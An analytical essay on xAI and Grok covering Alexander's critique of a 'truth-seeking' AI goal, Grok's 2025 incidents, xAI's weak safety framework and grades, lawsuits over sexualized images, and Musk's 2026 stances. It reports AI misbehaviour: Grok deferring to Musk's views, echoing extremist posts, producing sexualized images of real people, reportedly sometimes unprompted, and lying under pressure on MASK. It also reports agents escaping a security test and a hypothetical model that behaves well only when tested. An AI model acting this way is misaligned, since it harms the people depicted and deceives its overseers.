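Even if truth-seeking were a good goal, Alexander doubted that anyone could give it to an AI. Developers shape a model by rewarding some actions and punishing others, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions. He imagined an AI that passes every test of curiosity by finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could reach that goal by destroying the solar system, because an empty one would contain no atoms whose positions it didn't know.

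Alexander acknowledged that every lab has this problem, but he thought Musk's plan made it harder to solve. An AI that follows orders is useful now, so developers can practise on weak versions before they build strong ones. They might also ask a slightly superhuman obedient AI to solve alignment, whereas a maximally curious AI might prefer to study insects. If Musk told an obedient AI to be curious and it began cutting people open, he could tell it to stop, but he couldn't if he had made curiosity its deepest goal.

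Alexander believed that Musk was trying to avoid becoming a dictator, the danger Sutskever and Brockman had warned him about in 2017, by building an AI that was good in itself and so didn't need anyone to control it. Alexander replied that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and wouldn't be able to change it later. He preferred a world in which many people give different orders to many AIs. Musk and Altman had told Steven Levy something similar in 2015, and Alexander had objected to it then.

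### Grok in 2025

Two incidents in the first half of 2025 undercut xAI's description of Grok as truth-seeking. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's message, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

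In July, after xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. xAI apologized and said that a change to code outside the language model, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Musk instead said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". If Anyone Builds It recounts his complaint that adjusting the prompt had not worked because the trouble lay in the underlying model. He planned to train new versions on data with the bad material removed. Both accounts could be true if the faulty code exposed a weakness that the model already had, but Musk's is more worrying because a company can delete a line of code much more easily than it can change what a model has learned.

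That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. This bore on Musk's own question of whose morality an AI should have. xAI confirmed the behavior and said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company. Grok also sometimes replied as if it were Musk, which xAI did not want. xAI soon changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said.

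Yudkowsky and Soares count all this as a failure of the truth-seeking plan, for the reason they had predicted: nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Grok's behavior supports that explanation. xAI asked for well-substantiated claims and Grok called itself MechaHitler, and nobody at xAI seems to have wanted it to defer to Musk. The February prompt is different because someone at xAI told the model to disregard evidence. That was a failure to carry out the plan, and it would count against xAI even if the theory were perfect.

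Nobody has built an AI that really cares about truth, so none of it is evidence about how such an AI would treat people. The case against that part of Musk's argument rests on the reasoning about fruit flies and resources.

### A safety policy and its grades

xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025. Labs use such documents to say which dangers they test for and what results would stop a release. On misalignment, xAI set one threshold, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK, and said it planned to add others. MASK puts pressure on a model to support a particular conclusion and then checks whether it will say things it doesn't believe.

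Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety practices and whom thezvi quotes at length, called this "very silly". His main complaint was that such a test can't catch the most dangerous kind of model, one that pursues its own goals but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. He also thought the limit was far too high. It allows xAI, whose plan for surviving superintelligence is truthfulness, to release a model that lies almost half the time under pressure. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model could pass while rarely telling the truth. Grok 2 had lied in 63% of cases, evaded in 23% and been honest in 14%.

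xAI also stated in the framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker other than a government from stealing its critical model information. Stein-Perlman found this implausible and pointed out that xAI could have shown its evidence to an auditor. On the same day, news came out that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

Outside ratings of xAI's safety practices have fallen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company a D in July 2025, scoring it 1.23 on a scale where an A is 4, and ranked it just above Meta. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it an F and a score of 0.65, seventh out of nine companies. It got Fs for current harms, governance and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Its best grades were Ds, for its safety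 framework and information sharing. The reviewers credited the framework with some useful threat analysis, but found that nobody had clear authority to act on it, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Some of this reflects secrecy, since xAI was not among the five companies that answered the institute's survey. Other labs also did poorly, as no company scored above a C+ and six of the nine failed on existential safety. But it would be hard to dismiss the graders as Musk's enemies, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its pause letter, and one of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, was his expert witness against OpenAI.

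Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would also support AI safety research. He spoke warmly of Musk at the time, so his departure is not evidence of a quarrel over safety.

### Fourteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI began as a benefit corporation, like the company Musk had registered for OpenAI in 2017. Its purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

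xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites reporting by CNBC, notes that Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time. A Dailymotion summary of the CNBC story adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still describing the company as a benefit corporation in filings against OpenAI in May 2025. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the records, accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

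The change probably made little difference to how xAI behaved, because critics say Nevada law gives shareholders very little power to hold a company to its purpose. It matters more for Musk's argument, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning a legal commitment to the public good, and his own company dropped a much weaker one after about fourteen months. This adds to the irony a judge saw in his building a for-profit competitor.

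### The sexual-image cases

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. By January people were using them to make realistic fake sexual pictures of real women, and researchers warned that some images appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI responded by limiting the tools to paying users. On 16 January California's attorney general ordered the company to stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The attorneys general of more than 30 states also wrote to xAI that month. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists their demands, which included removing the existing images and letting X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures.

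Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and sold a "spicy mode" to win users for a lagging product (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). According to the suit, weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for the companies. Virginia also alleges that charging for the tools simply made the abuse profitable, and that X misled the public in January about its fixes, since people could still make sexualized images through Grok's separate app and website.

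Part of the evidence is Grok's published prompt, in which xAI told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Mowshowitz had pointed out similar lines in 2025, when the product had a 12+ age rating. The prompt he quoted also banned all sexual material involving children, including fiction, so xAI had thought about the danger but had also told Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt.

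The company, which now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded that such material is "abhorrent" and has no place on X or in Grok. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports a longer version of the statement, in which the company said that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards. The company also said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards and kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics.

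New Mexico's suit, filed on 1 December, challenges that defence more directly and names Musk personally. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the complaint is 83 pages long. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026) reports the state's claim that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, adults and minors, without their consent. The fullest account, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), says the complaint alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce such material, sometimes unprompted, and that managers dismissed or ignored them. New Mexico wants a jury trial, the companies' profits from the alleged conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Musk and the companies had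 not commented in the first reports.

No court has tested these claims. If Grok produced the images unprompted, the company can't put all the blame on users who broke its rules. If the staff warnings reached Musk, he can't say he didn't know. The cases are relevant to the older argument for founding a second lab, which only works if that lab is more careful than the ones it is meant to balance. They provide almost no evidence about whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would spare humanity.

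## Musk's positions in 2026 and the dispute over his consistency

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, before states sued over Grok's images. SpaceX listed its shares in June, so Musk had to describe his AI plans to investors as well as to the public. That year he also took on a customer whose AI he had called evil, told new employees that nobody would be able to control AI, and endorsed a rival's call to slow down. Whether these positions contradict one another, as critics think, depends on what Musk has wanted all along.

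### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the true nature of the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". It calls Grok a truth-seeking AI and defines truth-seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

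This definition is narrower than Musk's 2023 argument that a truth-seeking AI would want to keep people around, because it only covers how a model should form its beliefs. SpaceX then lists its "truth-seeking frontier model", its data centres and its access to posts on X as part of a "significant strategic advantage". Companies are liable for what they state in a prospectus, so SpaceX's lawyers had good reason to leave out speculation about superintelligence. The wording is therefore poor evidence that Musk has given up the 2023 argument.

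SpaceX listed among its risks that some Grok features, including a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, produce less reserved output by design, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX also named the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York as regulatory risks for xAI. Musk had asked President Obama to regulate AI in 2015, but a company has to disclose whatever might hurt its business, so the warning about regulation isn't hypocritical in itself.

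Former OpenAI employees gave a harsher assessment in a letter to investors in May. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, one of them said xAI's safety incidents were "far out of proportion to its market share". The letter cited a Washington Post report that xAI had just "two or three" people working on safety as of January.

SpaceX also told investors that Musk would control the company. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the shares on sale, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. In 2017 he told OpenAI's other founders that his control would "change quickly", but at SpaceX he can choose most directors for as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that shareholders would provide billions of dollars with no accountability measures for Musk.

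Musk's shares give him control of a frontier lab, although he wrote in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI. He may not have had AI in mind, since many technology founders keep control through shares like these and he ran SpaceX for two decades before it owned an AI lab.

### Selling computing power to a rival

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes directly with xAI. Musk once called its AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

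SpaceX's deal with Anthropic grew quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told regulators. In June, SpaceX said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $45 billion in all. By 26 October, when Anthropic filed to go public, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December, which would bring the monthly bill to about $3.1 billion. The total could be lower than $120.5 billion, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027.

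Anthropic has become SpaceX's largest customer. An unnamed buyer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5%, or about $5 billion, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company.

None of the terms Cape Fear Advisors lists concerns safety. The exit clause could work as a safeguard, since it would let SpaceX stop supplying a lab it came to consider dangerous, and Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. But SpaceX gave regulators commercial reasons for it. The company said it could easily redeploy the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. It also argued that because it could leave on 90 days' notice, its business did not depend on the contract, so it did not have to publish it. The later agreements delayed the first possible exit by several months, which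 weakens the clause as a safeguard.

Musk's tone toward Anthropic changed, but the reason is harder to establish than the change itself. By August he was praising Anthropic to his own staff. In November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported a sarcastic remark he made about Anthropic possibly creating the superintelligence it fears. The revenue is enough to explain the deal, whether or not he had changed his mind about Claude.

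Whether the deal is good for safety depends on which side one takes in the dispute that began with OpenAI. On the counterweight argument, a well-supplied Anthropic makes it less likely that OpenAI or Google will pull ahead alone. On the race objection, the deal speeds up the race, because hundreds of thousands of chips help one leading lab move faster and put pressure on the others to keep up. SpaceX now also earns money from the race even when its own model is behind.

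### The August argument

In July 2026, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he still worried about AI but had come to a more optimistic "philosophical conclusion". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes him: "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI." He added that one could be sad about that "or join the club". The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a security test and hacked another company.

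A month later he made a stronger claim to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he joined a video meeting on the day the purchase closed. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026) reported that he also said AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, so SpaceX had to "build the technology before other companies did". This wording is a reporter's paraphrase of what five anonymous people remembered, and it may leave out part of his reasoning.

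Landymore (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, a Futurism article, that the argument makes no sense. He asked why it matters whether Musk builds AI first if it will inevitably escape control. A country might build nuclear weapons to deter others from using theirs, but Landymore thought this didn't help Musk, who in the analogy expects the war to happen anyway. He added that Musk had not even argued coherently that only his company could be trusted to build AI safely.

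Musk has a better reply than Landymore allows, because developers who lose control of an AI may still have influenced its values. Parents can't control their adult children, but how they raised them still matters. If an AI keeps the values its developers gave it after it stops taking their orders, it matters a great deal who those developers are, and even more if nobody can correct the AI later. This reply would also fit the truth-seeking AI he has proposed since 2023.

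This reply works only if developers can choose an AI's lasting values. No lab has shown that it can, and xAI failed to get even Grok, a much weaker system than the ones Musk fears, to behave as it wanted. xAI would also have to choose better values than its rivals, or instil them more reliably. Its F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index is evidence against this.

The argument also depends on the first lab determining the outcome. That might happen if one AI improved so fast that nobody could catch up. If several labs reached the same level within a few months of each other, the world would have a mixture of AIs, and the leader's values would matter less.

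The most serious problem is the hurry. Developers can fix a mistake in an AI that obeys them, but they may get only one attempt at an AI that doesn't, so Musk's own premise is a reason to go slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 60% chance of giving its AI decent values, and that xAI would have a 70% chance if it took its time. If rushing to overtake the rival lowers xAI's chance to 55%, everyone would have been better off if xAI had stayed behind.

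The argument therefore only works if the rivals' values are bad enough to outweigh the risks of rushing. Musk believed that about Google in 2015. It is harder for him to believe it about Anthropic, which, by Pearl's account, he most wanted to catch and praised at the same meeting.

### "Dario is right"

That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories thought no lab could risk slowing down alone.

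In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Musk first suggested that the resignation was part of a "psy op", a campaign of psychological manipulation. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk soon reversed himself, said he had long been sounding the alarm, and more or less agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

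On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on labs to slow, but not stop, the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that a global agreement eventually include China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

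Musk posted, "Dario is right."

Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, took this as support for slowing the industry. Musk soon clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the danger, but not with all of his plan for slowing down and regulating AI, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

A few days after his post, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release, so that no company would be the only judge of its own models. He argued that labs could start immediately, without waiting for a new regulator. He also found it absurd that people at OpenAI and Anthropic talked of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. Yet Musk had just accepted roughly the same odds himself, and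 SpaceX had sold shares to the public three months earlier.

His testing plan has some merit, since competitors know what to look for and have a strong motive to find it. But they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find and to copy what they are testing. In April Musk had testified that xAI "partly" trained its AI by imitating OpenAI's models. Unlike Amodei's plan, Musk's would slow a lab down only if a test found a problem serious enough to delay a release.

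Grech's criticism is that Musk gave up nothing by endorsing the slowdown. On 14 September President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later Grech wrote that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had just backed, and he called this cowardice. That is a little unfair to Musk, whom Legum quotes as saying that same week that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point". But Musk had always believed AI was dangerous, and he had already stepped back from the slowdown, which was what Trump had rejected.

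His companies did not slow down either. Legum reported that in the week of the summit, xAI again asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law that restricts the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent. SpaceX was still signing or amending its computing agreements with Anthropic in October.

### Four readings of the record

Musk says he has always tried to stop any one person or company from controlling AGI. The founding of OpenAI supports this claim best, because he gave about $38 million to a nonprofit that was supposed to spread AI widely, and he took no stake in it. Scott Alexander, in his essay on xAI, also thought Musk was trying to avoid becoming a dictator. SpaceX's share structure is the hardest fact to reconcile with this claim, because it gives Musk lasting control over a frontier lab and, unlike his 2017 proposal, includes no plan to dilute that control.

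The opposite reading is that Musk objects to a single controller of AGI only when it is someone else. Sutskever and Brockman feared this in 2017, and his terms that September are still the best evidence for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes a related charge in *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI*, where he writes that the richest man in the world has built a language model, Grok, "that spouts propaganda in his image". The Anthropic deal counts against this reading. Someone who wanted sole control of AGI would keep his chips to train his own model rather than lease them to a lab that was ahead of him. The lease does give Musk some power over Anthropic, but SpaceX gave up part of that power when it accepted longer fixed periods.

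OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Musk was suing because he had a competitor to protect. On that view, his safety arguments serve a business rivalry. Legum has a similar suspicion about the whole industry, and points out that SpaceX both sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. He quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI may be using safety as a pretext to get the government to ban cheaper open-source products. The Cursor meeting fits this reading best, because Musk made his safety argument and complained about losing in the same speech. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, that SpaceX and Cursor had also been preparing a joint model to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

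McNamee's version fits the companies he was talking about better than it fits Musk. Musk declined to back Amodei's regulatory plan and wanted Chinese labs to take part in his testing scheme. His commercial interest is also mixed, since a slowdown would give xAI time to catch up but might reduce what SpaceX's biggest customer spends on chips. The main problem with the rivalry reading is that Musk was urging Obama to regulate AI in 2015, before he had a lab of his own to protect.

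The remaining possibility is that Musk sincerely fears AI and believes that nobody can stop it. He is the main proponent of this reading too. It best fits the July interview and his 2023 statement that he would pause AI if he could. It also resolves most of the apparent contradictions, because someone who holds both views can sign a pause letter, predict that AI will escape control and still build it.

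Musk's decision to build AI despite fearing it doesn't explain why xAI reportedly had two or three people working on safety. He could have hired more without anyone else's agreement, and someone with that fear would be expected to. The closest to a defence comes from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. He disputed part of the criticism when Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. xAI may well have done more testing than it disclosed, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

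Musk's belief that AI cannot be stopped also became harder to defend in September. The usual argument for it, which the petition's signatories had made, is that a lab that slows down alone loses. That argument is weaker when the heads of two leading rivals say publicly that they want to slow down. If Musk was building AI only because the others would not stop, this was his best chance in a decade to find out whether they would. He may have doubted that China would join, or that Altman and Amodei meant it. But he offered them a testing scheme and did not say what it would take for SpaceX to slow down too.
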